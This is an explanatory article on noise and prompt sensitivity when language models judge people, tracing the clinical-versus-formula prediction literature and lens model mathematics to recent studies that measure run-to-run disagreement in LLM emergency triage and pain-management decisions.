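# Noise and Prompt Sensitivity in Language Model Judgments of People

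## Why repeatability favoured formulas over clinicians

A large language model, a program trained on text to predict the next word, can assign a patient a triage category from their notes or rank applicants from their applications. Noise is unwanted variation in such judgments, where the same person gets different verdicts on the same facts. Some noise appears when someone runs the same request again. Some appears when the instruction is reworded or the record is laid out differently, and this part is called prompt sensitivity. Psychologists had studied the human version of the problem for decades before language models, mostly in a long argument over whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people.

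### Two ways of combining facts

The argument concerns how facts are combined after they have been collected. In clinical judgment, a person combines them mentally, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues, and reaches a prediction or a decision. A statistical rule is a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table, that turns the recorded facts into a score. The older literature calls such rules "actuarial" or "mechanical". Grove and Meehl (1996) make this distinction in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, and they use "clinical" to cover parole boards and admissions committees as well as doctors.

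The facts that a formula combines can still come from expert judgment. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine dimensions and also gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had found useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating.

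Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of 1,035 inmates whom Pennsylvania's parole interviewers saw between October 1977 and May 1978. The interviewers had the full file, met the inmate, and rated such things as the risk of future crime on four- or five-point scales. The board reached a final decision in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. Within a year, the board classed about a quarter of the parolees as failures, for reasons such as absconding or committing a new offence. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted these outcomes, with a highest correlation of .06. A rule with three inputs (type of offence, number of convictions, and rule violations in the last year of prison) reached .22. That is still a weak prediction, but it was better than the interviewers' ratings, even though they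 also had these three facts.

### What the comparisons found

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, and in every one the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on Meehl's work, credits the book with making the question central to applied psychology. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. They treated a difference as decisive only if it was about as large as the difference between a 50% and a 60% hit rate. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the clinician. Grove and Meehl published the full analysis in 2000 with David Zald and three other colleagues.

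Since nearly half of the studies were ties, the safe conclusion is that formulas do at least as well as clinicians, often better, and cost less. The result is stronger than the count alone suggests, because clinicians in most of the studies had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more information than the clinicians. The 8 exceptions also had nothing in common that would identify a field where clinicians excel. Dawes and colleagues cite some medical cases in which doctors won, including an intensive-care specialist who predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. That specialist had examined the patients, which the scoring system could not do, and a later version of the system beat such judgments.

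### Why formulas did better

Grove and Meehl name two causes: people cannot give each fact its best weight, and they do not apply their own weights consistently.

A formula's more obvious advantage is its weights. A regression equation fitted to past cases gives each fact the weight that best predicts the outcome, and Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* summarises research in which such equations outperform clinical intuition. Fitted weights also did better than unweighted sums in the 136 studies. But weights can't be the whole explanation. Grove and Meehl cite a finding by Dawes and Bernard Corrigan that randomly chosen weights perform as well as weights copied from the clinician's own judgments. If random weights can match an expert's, much of what a formula adds must come from using the same weights every time.

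A lack of feedback may also explain why formulas did better. A doctor who never learns what became of a patient has little chance to improve, whereas a formula is built from known outcomes. Yet when Lewis Goldberg (1965) told judges immediately whether each diagnosis was right, over 861 trials, they still did much worse than a formula that gave four test scores equal weight. Grove and Meehl point out that a clinician who learns from feedback that some fact matters may not remember to use it with the next patient, but an equation is more repeatable because it uses every fact a statistician puts into it in every case.

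Clinicians are also free to gather extra facts, but Dawes and colleagues remark that irrelevant ones can distract them. Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study is consistent with this. College counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from an aptitude test, school grades, a personality inventory, an eight-page personal form and an interview. Despite the extra facts, they did no better for women than an equation that used only the aptitude test and school grades, and they did worse for men. The study can't show which of the extra facts, if any, misled the counsellors.

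Repeatability is the advantage that matters most here, and a method called lens model analysis isolates it. The analysis splits a judge's verdicts into three parts:

- a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce;
- a part that is steady but that no weighted sum captures, which presumably reflects intuition about how facts combine;
- a random part, which comes and goes when the facts are the same.

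According to Dawes and colleagues, only the first part is related to the outcome. A formula keeps that part and drops the others. This is why, in another of Goldberg's studies, equations fitted to clinicians' own ratings predicted the true diagnosis better than the clinicians did. Repeatability alone does not make a judge accurate, however, because the intuitive part was perfectly steady and contributed nothing to the prediction.

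### Noise, bias and the three kinds of noise

Nearly seventy years after Meehl's book, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein examined random error in judgment more broadly in *Noise* (2021). They define bias as error that pushes judgments in one direction on average. In their own summary of the book, also titled *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate bias with a team of shooters whose shots all land below and to the left of the bullseye, and noise with a team whose shots scatter around the target.

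The two kinds of error add up in a simple way, which Kahneman set out for Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a clinician overestimates patients' risk by 3 points on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. The mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. Training that eliminated the bias would reduce it to 16, while removing the noise instead would reduce it to 9.

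Measuring noise requires giving the same case to several judges, or to one judge several times, and comparing the judgments. The book calls this a noise audit. It doesn't require knowing the correct answer. When an insurance company ran one, executives expected their underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by about 10%, but they differed by 55%. In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

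The book divides this spread into three kinds. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages: one is severe, another lenient. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges rank the cases. A judge who is severe in general may go easy on young defendants, while a lenient colleague comes down hard on repeat offenders, and such differences are often the largest source of the three. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who is tired on Monday and patient on Thursday. (*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that the book strictly counts occasion noise as a part of pattern noise and calls the lasting part "stable pattern noise".)

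### The same division for a language model

A language model's noise comes from random draws between possible words, not from moods. Given a prompt containing the instruction and the person's record, the model computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again from the longer text until the answer is complete. If "urgent" has a probability of 0.7 when the verdict is drawn and "routine" has 0.3, about three runs in ten will send the patient to the routine queue. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a less probable word. Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so an early draw can start a different line of reasoning and change the probabilities of the final verdict.

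Rewording a prompt can change the probability of each answer before the model samples one. These probabilities depend on all the words in the prompt, so phrasing the same facts differently can lower an answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.4.

| Kind of noise | Among human judges | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One judge is more severe than another overall | One model or prompt gives higher ratings than another overall |
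| Pattern | Two judges rank the same cases differently | Two models or prompts react differently to one particular person |
| Occasion | One judge decides the same case differently on another day | The same model and prompt give a different verdict on another run |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar division mathematically. Its formula splits the variance of a model's scores into parts for the item (here, the person), the prompt, particular pairings of the two, the model, and the temperature, plus a remainder. The person's part is the variation one wants. The paper counts the prompt's part as error only if the different wordings ask for the same thing, with the same rubric and the same form of answer. If one prompt asks how ill a patient is and another asks how long the patient can wait, different answers are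 not noise, because the questions are different.

Unlike a court, which has many judges at once, a hospital will probably run one model with one prompt for every patient, so level noise can't be seen from inside the hospital. It becomes visible when the supplier replaces the model, someone edits the prompt, or a patient goes to another hospital with a different system. Pattern noise also remains. In the paper's formula, fixing the model and the temperature removes their overall effect on the scores but leaves the terms for how they interact with particular items and prompts.

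### The expectation of noise-free machines

Before language models came into wide use, the standard view was that a computer would have no noise. Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, predicted that a program trained on a person's choices would choose better than the person because it would be "noise free", and advised replacing people with algorithms whenever possible. Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, reports that Kahneman explained in April 2018 that an algorithm given the same problem twice produces the same output. Sibony and Sunstein call this a large part of why algorithms perform as well as they do. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, applied the argument to government agencies.

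The expectation was sound for the algorithms these writers had in mind. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein describes a program that predicts which defendants are too risky to release on bail. It outperformed human judges, in his view because it is less biased and "not at all noisy". Kahneman's favourite example was the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborns that removes nearly all noise among physicians. Both are fixed procedures that take a set list of inputs and involve no chance.

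Kahneman was more guarded about artificial intelligence in general. Around the time of the book, The Conversation reported that he was "not yet an enthusiast" for handing judgment over to it. The *Michigan Law Review* piece objects that the book treats machine learning as if it were a hand-written rule, when models learn from noisy human decisions and chance in the training can produce two different models from the same data. This is a fair point about where a model's rule comes from, but the claim about repeatability still holds, because a conventional risk model, once trained, returns the same score for the same inputs. Unlike a risk model, a language model samples its words at random and takes in prose rather than a fixed list of numbers.

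Language models are not necessarily noisier than people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal interpretation, found much more disagreement among people than among models, even across different model families, settings and prompts, although interpreting a text is a different task from predicting what a person will do. A language model could well be more consistent than a panel of clinicians but less consistent than a formula.

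Formula-like consistency means giving the same answer to the same facts, however often someone asks and however the facts are worded. A formula gives the same answer each time because arithmetic involves no chance. Wording doesn't affect it directly because its inputs are numbers that someone has already coded from the record. Dawes and colleagues concede that nearly all inputs to statistical models pass through human coding of this sort, so noise can enter before the formula is applied. A language model reads the words itself, so it can answer one wording the same way every time and still change its answer when the wording changes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested models on choices between two options and set the locally run ones to always take the most probable next word, so random sampling could not explain any change in their verdicts. Informal filler words, added to the text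 at a realistic rate, still changed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, compared with about 2% of a GPT model's.

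## How much accuracy a judge loses to noise

How much accuracy a judge loses to noise depends on its reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences in how it rates people. A judge with a reliability of 1 has no noise. Accuracy here means validity, the correlation between the judgments and the outcome they should predict.

### The attenuation formula

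Suppose a doctor rates each patient's risk. Each rating has a steady part, which is the average the doctor would reach by rating the same record over and over. It also has a random part, which changes from one occasion to the next and has nothing to do with how the patient later fares. The definition of a correlation shows what the random part does:

validity = covariance of ratings and outcome ÷ (standard deviation of ratings × standard deviation of outcome)

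The covariance comes entirely from the steady part, so noise leaves it unchanged. Noise does increase the standard deviation of the ratings, which makes the whole fraction smaller. Reliability is the variance of the steady part divided by the variance of the ratings, so the steady part's standard deviation is √reliability times that of the ratings. Substituting this gives the attenuation formula:

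observed validity = noise-free validity × √reliability

A judge with a validity of .40 and a reliability of .64 would therefore reach .40 ÷ .80 = .50 without noise. Goldberg (1970) uses similar numbers in *Man Versus Model of Man*. He imagines a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre whose ratings of callers have a validity of about .40, and asks whether anything other than collecting outcome data could raise it to .50. He thinks this might be possible, because boredom, fatigue and illness make a clinician rate the same case differently on different days, and this random error can only reduce accuracy.

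Reliability is easy to estimate by having the same judge rate the same people twice and correlating the two sets of ratings, provided that the noise is independent and equally large both times. Validity is proportional to the square root of reliability because noise affects both sets of ratings in that correlation but only one of the two variables correlated to measure validity. Accuracy therefore falls slowly as noise grows. A judge with a reliability of .90 keeps 95% of the noise-free validity, and one with a reliability of .50 still keeps 71%.

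Running a language model twice on every record gives the same kind of estimate. The estimate covers only the noise between identical runs if both use the same prompt, but it also includes prompt sensitivity if the wording changes.

Removing noise leaves the judge's steady mistakes in place, and a correlation does not register bias that raises everyone's score equally.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

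Goldberg tested the idea on data that Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. About half had a clear diagnosis of psychosis, and the rest had a clear diagnosis of neurosis. All had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the profiles and rated each one on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores. If they were right, a formula that merely adds up scores should do poorly.

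For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the true diagnoses. The equation is a model of the judge. It keeps the average weight the psychologist gave each score and leaves out the noise. The model should predict the diagnosis better than the psychologist if the psychologist's departures from it came from fatigue or distraction, and worse if they came from real insight into patterns.

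### The lens model equation

The balance between these two effects follows from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, explain that a judge cannot observe the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, which act like a lens between the two. Here the cues are the 11 test scores. One regression predicts the judge's ratings from the cues, and another predicts the true outcome from the same cues. The lens model equation combines them:

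r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's validity.
- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it. It measures how predictable the outcome is.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge's weights are as good as the best ones.
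- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, that is, between the leftover part of the ratings and the leftover part of the outcome.

The equation is easiest to derive if ratings and outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1. The weighted sum for the ratings then has a standard deviation of Rs, and the leftover part has a standard deviation of √(1−Rs²). For the outcomes, these are Re and √(1−Re²). In a regression, the leftover part never correlates with any weighted sum of the cues, so the correlation between ratings and outcomes is the sum of two terms. The two weighted sums contribute G·Re·Rs, and the two leftovers contribute the rest.

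A model of the judge is a weighted sum of the cues, so its Rs is 1. That makes √(1−Rs²) zero, so the leftovers contribute nothing and the model's validity is G·Re.

For the typical psychologist in Goldberg's study, G was .68, Re was .46, Rs was .77 and C was .08. The weighted sums contribute .68 × .46 × .77 = .24 to validity and the leftovers about .05. Their total differs slightly from the observed validity of .28 because each term is an average over 29 people. The typical model's validity is .68 × .46 = .31. Replacing a psychologist with an equation therefore gained about .07 in validity from consistency but lost about .05 from useful judgment that the equation could not reproduce. The leftover part of a judgment was slightly related to the outcome in these data, although Dawes, Faust and Meehl held that only the weighted-sum part is.

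### Better weights gained more than consistency

| Predictor of the diagnosis | Validity |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of all 11 scores | .46 |
| Simple actuarial formula | .44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | .31 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | .14 |

The gain from modelling was small, but 86% of the models beat the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the models still did better 72% of the time. The result varied by clinic. All 29 models did better at one clinic with 200 patients, but at another with 181 patients the typical psychologist beat the typical model by .20 to .13.

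Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists partly cancelled their individual errors and raised validity from .28 to .35. The simple formula, which adds three of the MMPI scores, subtracts two others and ignores the remaining six, reached .44. According to the lens model equation, the typical psychologist's validity would have been .31 with the same weights and perfect consistency, and about .40 with the best weights and the usual inconsistency.

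Removing one judge's noise therefore added little accuracy here, while better weights added much more. Goldberg also found no relationship between a psychologist's consistency (Rs) and accuracy.

### Noise or strategy

A low Rs can come from noise, but it can also come from a strategy that no weighted sum can capture, which weakens the comparison. A clinician might rate a patient as psychotic when exactly one of two scores is high, and as neurotic otherwise. This clinician could rate each patient the same way every time and have a reliability of 1. Yet if each score is high for half the patients, independently of the other, neither score correlates with the ratings, and Rs is zero. A judge who uses facts that the researchers did not record will also have a low Rs.

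Some papers ignore this difference. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) defines Rs as the reliability of judgments. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) estimates occasion noise, the variation within one judge, as 1−Rs². It cites a 1976 study of 16 insurance managers as an example of people applying their own policies with low to moderate consistency. The managers' Rs on new cases ranged from .45 to .70.

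The managers' results are harder to interpret. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) include the same study in their review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, and report that the managers' equations predicted which insurance salesmen would succeed worse than the managers did, by .08. If the managers had departed from their equations only through noise, the equations should have predicted better. Some of the gap may come from poorly estimated weights in the equations, since the study had more than 60 cues and only 200 cases.

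In simulations by Leipold et al., omitting cues and interactions also badly biased estimates of G calculated in the usual way.

The direct way to separate noise from strategy is to show judges some cases twice. Doherty and a colleague did this in a study of university salaries, where 25 of the 175 profiles were repeats. Goldberg's data on psychologists provide only indirect evidence. He notes that in many clinical tasks an equation predicts a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own reliability would allow, which suggests that a good part of the variation the equation doesn't predict is noise.

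Even without repeated cases, Rs limits how much accuracy the psychologists could have lost to noise. The part of their ratings that follows a weighted sum is the same every time, so their reliability is at least Rs². The square root of reliability is then at least .77, and by the attenuation formula the typical psychologist's noise-free validity is at most .28 ÷ .77 = .36. Even without any noise, the typical psychologist would have been much less accurate than the simple formula.

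### Consistent but imperfect weights

Goldberg's result does not show whether a model of a judge succeeds because it preserves the judge's expertise or only because it is consistent. Dawes answers this question using the random-weights comparison that Grove and Meehl cite.

To make it, Dawes and Corrigan put every cue on a common scale and decided in advance whether a high value should count for or against the outcome. A computer then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each study. The table gives the average validities for the four of their studies that concern people. The last column gives the validity of regression weights on cases not used to fit them.

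| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, so little of the models' accuracy came from the judges' sense of how much each fact matters. In Dawes's view, the judges' expertise lay in knowing which facts to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Consistency sometimes helps far more than it did in Goldberg's study. In the Illinois row, replacing the judges with models of them raised validity by .17.

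Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank people similarly. If X and Y are unrelated facts on the same scale, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double give results that still correlate at .80. Equal weights also avoid the error that comes from estimating weights on a small sample. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each fact before its weights beat equal ones on new cases.

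The psychiatric patients are the exception in the table, with fitted weights reaching .46 and equal weights only .34. But the simple formula that reached .44 on the same patients also weights its scores equally. It does better mainly because it leaves out six of the scores. The advantage of the better weights in Goldberg's study therefore came largely from choosing the right scores, and fine adjustments added little.

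In a 1976 study, 43 bank loan officers judged from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and models of their judgments were right about 72%, so the officers at first seemed to be a counterexample. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the models did better than the officers. Predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right about 80% of the firms, better than both the officers and their models.

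*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) later pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers; the published version (2008) counts 249. In the 2007 data, average validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for their models. Judges did better in tasks where they were more consistent (validity correlated .52 with Rs), but validity correlated more strongly with G (.77). Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues and a chance to learn from feedback, so validities for judgments of real patients or applicants should be far lower.

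Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies that gave judges feedback, which makes their review a better guide to ordinary practice. Across 52 tasks, models beat judges by .07 on average and did better in 42 of them. The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts. The expert gain matches the one in Goldberg's study, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. Correcting for flaws such as measurement error raised the overall estimate to .23 in a smaller set of studies. That figure is for ideal measurements, so a hospital or employer should expect a smaller gain.

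*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) isolated the effect of inconsistency on accuracy more directly. It used data on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, then formed an overall rating in their heads. The outcome was supervisors' ratings of job performance. In one simulation, a computer drew seven random positive weights and applied the same weights to every candidate's ratings. In another, it drew new weights for each candidate.

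| Candidates | Psychologists | Same random weights for everyone | New random weights for each candidate | Simple sum | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (231) | .17 | .18 | .09 | .19 | .25 |
| Company B, 1980s (195) | .16 | .34 | .16 | .33 | .40 |
| Company B, 1990s (421) | .13 | .24 | .12 | .22 | .30 |

Both simulations drew their weights from the same range, so neither had better weights on average. Changing the weights from one candidate to the next roughly halved validity, which by the attenuation formula corresponds to a reliability of about .25.

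The psychologists at Company B did hardly better than weights that changed with every candidate, but each psychologist may have been more consistent than this suggests. Each dataset included 23 to 30 psychologists, who rated about 8 to 14 candidates each on average, so Yu and Kuncel had to pool their ratings. If one psychologist was stricter than another, or cared more about leadership, the difference counted as inconsistency even if both were perfectly steady. The inconsistency hurt the companies just as much either way, because they were comparing candidates whom different psychologists had rated.

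### From scores to verdicts

Validity describes how well scores correspond to outcomes across a group. Each patient or applicant gets a single verdict, and noise can change that verdict even when it hardly affects validity across the group.

Suppose a judge says yes to a particular person with probability p. Two independent runs disagree if the first gives yes and the second no, which has probability p(1−p), or if the first gives no and the second yes, which has the same probability. Adding them gives the disagreement rate:

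disagreement rate = 2p(1−p)

If a model would send a patient to the urgent queue in 70% of runs, two runs disagree 42% of the time. Disagreement falls to 18% if the model would choose the urgent queue in 90% of runs, and to 2% if it would do so in 99%. The maximum is 50%, when the model would choose the urgent queue in half of runs.

The rate has to be calculated for each person before averaging. If a model always outputs yes for half the applicants and no for the other half, 50% of its answers are yes overall, but its answer for each applicant never changes between runs.

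Many systems produce a score and then apply a cutoff, so p depends on how far the person's steady score is from the cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at .90 between runs. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Two runs disagree 50% of the time for someone whose steady score is exactly at the cutoff, 39% for someone 2 points away, 11% at 5 points, and about 0.2% at 10 points.

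When the cutoff is in the middle of the distribution, 14% of all verdicts change between two runs. About a sixth of the people have steady scores within 2 points of the cutoff, and they account for more than half of the changes. The two-fifths within 5 points account for 93%. Everyone else almost always gets the same verdict in both runs, as they would from a formula.

Under the same assumptions, the share of verdicts that change when the cutoff is in the middle is arccos(reliability) ÷ π. The table compares this share with the effect on accuracy.

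| Correlation between runs (reliability) | Share of noise-free validity kept | Verdicts that change between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| .99 | 99% | 5% |
| .95 | 97% | 10% |
| .90 | 95% | 14% |
| .80 | 89% | 20% |
| .64 | 80% | 28% |

When a judge's scores correlate at .95 between runs, one verdict in ten still changes, although the noise reduces accuracy by almost nothing. The problem looks worse when only a few people can succeed. If an employer interviews the top tenth of applicants and the scores correlate at .90 between runs, only about 6% of all verdicts change, but nearly a third of the applicants chosen in the first run would not be chosen in the second.

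These changes reduce accuracy only slightly because they mostly affect people the judge rates as borderline. Choosing one borderline applicant over another makes little difference to the employer's results, but it determines whether an applicant gets an interview. A formula with a cutoff also separates people who barely differ, and the cutoff may be just as arbitrary, but running the formula again would give a rejected applicant the same result.

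## How much verdicts on the same person differ between identical runs

The direct way to measure a disagreement rate is to count the pairs of identical runs that give different verdicts. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this for emergency department decisions about patients.

### Sixteen patients and six decisions

The study used descriptions of sixteen invented patients. Each run took one patient through emergency care in five calls to the model. The model set the urgency, ordered tests, decided given the results whether to admit the patient and whether to escalate to intensive care, chose pain relief, and wrote the documentation, including any referral. The researchers scored six yes-or-no outcomes from each run. They ran the main model, which the software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times on every patient at its default settings.

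Ten runs make 45 pairs, so 16 patients with six decisions each gave 4,320 comparisons. The two verdicts differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

Of the 96 combinations of a patient and a decision, 75 got the same verdict in all ten runs. In the other 21, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time, and in three of these the ten runs split five to five. One would expect this pattern if noise mattered only for people near a cutoff. But ten identical verdicts do not prove that the verdict would never change, because a verdict with a 95% chance of appearing in each run would still appear in all ten about 60% of the time.

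The 8.7% also depends on which patients the researchers chose. They wrote twelve of the sixteen so that each area of care had a clear, an intermediate and a borderline case. A hospital whose patients are mostly clear cases would probably see less disagreement. An earlier attempt with four patients gave 13.6%, which shows how unstable the figure is with so few cases.

### Vague criteria as a source of noise

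Disagreement ranged from 2.2% for escalation to intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled substances. Some of this range reflects how often the model chose each action. It chose escalation in 14% of runs and admission in 64%. If every patient had the same 14% chance of escalation, two runs would disagree 2 × .14 × .86 = 24% of the time, which is the maximum for that rate. The same calculation gives a maximum of 46% for admission. Bellibatlu and colleagues divided each decision's disagreement rate by its maximum, and the results still ranged from .05 for prescribing any opioid to .42 for caution over controlled substances.

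The wording of the question may explain part of the remaining difference. Published guidelines define levels of urgency and steps of pain relief, but the prompt about controlled substances asked whether caution was needed without giving any criteria. In one run the model might apply "caution" to anyone who receives an opioid, and in the next only to patients with a history of addiction. Two doctors who interpreted the word differently would disagree consistently, whereas a model's interpretation can change from run to run, so the vague wording can lead to different verdicts in identical runs.

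The study cannot separate the effect of vague criteria from real uncertainty about the patients. Caution over controlled substances was the noisiest decision for three of the six models tested, which is consistent with a badly defined question. Leaving that decision out lowers the main model's overall rate only to 6.8%, so vague criteria do not explain all of the noise. The figures for single decisions are also rough. With sixteen patients, the 95% interval for caution over controlled substances runs from 6% to 30%.

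Early decisions also affect later ones, because a patient the model rates as less urgent may get different tests and then different treatment. Escalation to intensive care varied least, even though it comes after two earlier steps.

| Model | Runs | Pairs of runs that disagree | Noisiest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 10 | 2.5% | Controlled substances |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 6.7% | Controlled substances |
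| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 8.7% | Controlled substances |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 9.5% | High urgency |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 21.5% | High urgency |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10 | 23.7% | Referral |

The two smallest models whose size is public, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, are at opposite ends of the table, so size did not predict noise here. Each model ran at its own default settings, so the table compares models together with their settings. Lowering the temperature removed most of the noise from the four models that the researchers ran on a laptop.

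Comparing totals between runs can miss changes in individual verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Omar and colleagues ran 100 emergency cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions. If five patients moved from urgent to routine and five others moved the opposite way, the share of urgent patients would stay the same even though ten people's verdicts had changed.

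### Pain care: larger gaps between models than between runs

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured noise in many more models. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, because some models ran both with and without written reasoning, or on different software. In the larger part of the study, 17 configurations judged 50 cases that a clinician wrote for the public dataset Q-Pain. Each configuration rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10, decided whether to offer an opioid, and chose a low or high dose. Each prompt ran three times at a temperature of 0.7.

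The table shows how often two runs of the same prompt differed, for ten of the configurations. The last column gives the share of responses that offered the high dose when the patient was a white man, the study's reference case.

| Configuration | Pain rating differs | Opioid offer differs | High-dose verdict differs | High dose for reference patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, run locally | 3.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 6% |
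| Gemma 3 12B, hosted | 3.3% | 0% | 1.2% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.5% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 50% |
| Beam | 26.1% | 6.8% | 12.7% | 48% |
| GLM-4.6, no reasoning | 30.2% | 2.0% | 17.3% | 46% |
| GLM-4.6, with reasoning | 40.6% | 4.9% | 23.7% | 33% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 50.5% | 15.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.7% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 93% |

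Ratings changed more often than yes-or-no decisions in most configurations, as expected from a scale with eleven levels. Ministral 3 gave a different pain rating in half of the pairs but a different high-dose verdict in only 7% of them.

Llama 3.3 70B, another model in the study, showed no disagreement between runs because it offered an opioid in every response. The local copy of Gemma 3 also gave the same answer in every run of a given prompt, but it refused an opioid in about a quarter of its responses. Only Gemma's result shows that a model can distinguish between patients consistently across runs.

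In the three hosted models that ran with both less and more written reasoning, more reasoning raised disagreement between identical runs over whether to offer an opioid: from 2.7% to 7.0% in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 2.0% to 4.9% in GLM-4.6, and from 3.0% to 6.8% in gpt-oss 120B. Longer reasoning involves more random draws, which could explain the increase. But DeepSeek and gpt-oss also went from offering opioids to almost every patient to offering them to fewer, which left more room for disagreement. Disagreement over the dose fell in gpt-oss and rose in the other two models.

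Verdicts depended far more on the choice of model than on the run. The reference patient got the high dose in 6% of responses from the local Gemma 3 and in 93% from Llama 3.2. Switching models would therefore change the high-dose verdict at least 87% of the time, whereas rerunning either one changes it less than 8% of the time. This difference between models is called level noise, and a hospital that uses only one model can't detect it.

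The same model gave different results on different systems. The hosted copy of Gemma 3 recommended the high dose to the reference patient in 31% of responses, compared with 6% for the local copy, which stored the model's weights less precisely to save memory. The two copies' pain ratings were almost the same, but their doses correlated at only about .4 across prompts, so they also disagreed about which patients should get more. The copies differed in software, provider and prompt format as well as precision, and Young and Matthews do not claim to know which of these was responsible. A supplier's technical change could therefore alter more of a hospital's prescriptions than random sampling does.

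A repeatable verdict can also be poor. Llama 3.2's high-dose verdict was the same in more than 90% of pairs, but its full answer matched the clinician's reference answer in only 5% of responses. The 5% is a rough measure of quality because the reference answer was a low dose in all 50 cases, and a higher dose may suit some of these patients.

### How noise can hide bias

Both studies measured noise to interpret tests for bias. A common test changes the patient's race in the record, runs the model once on each version, and counts how often the verdict changes. Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the model had been run twice on the same record.

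Suppose the model says yes with probability p for one version of the record and q for the other. The chance that one run on each version gives different verdicts is

p(1−q) + q(1−p) = average of 2p(1−p) and 2q(1−q) + (p−q)²

The average is the noise in the two versions. If race has no effect, p equals q, the last term is zero, and verdicts change between versions exactly as often as they do between identical runs. If race does have an effect, the share of verdicts that change rises by only the square of that effect, (p − q)².

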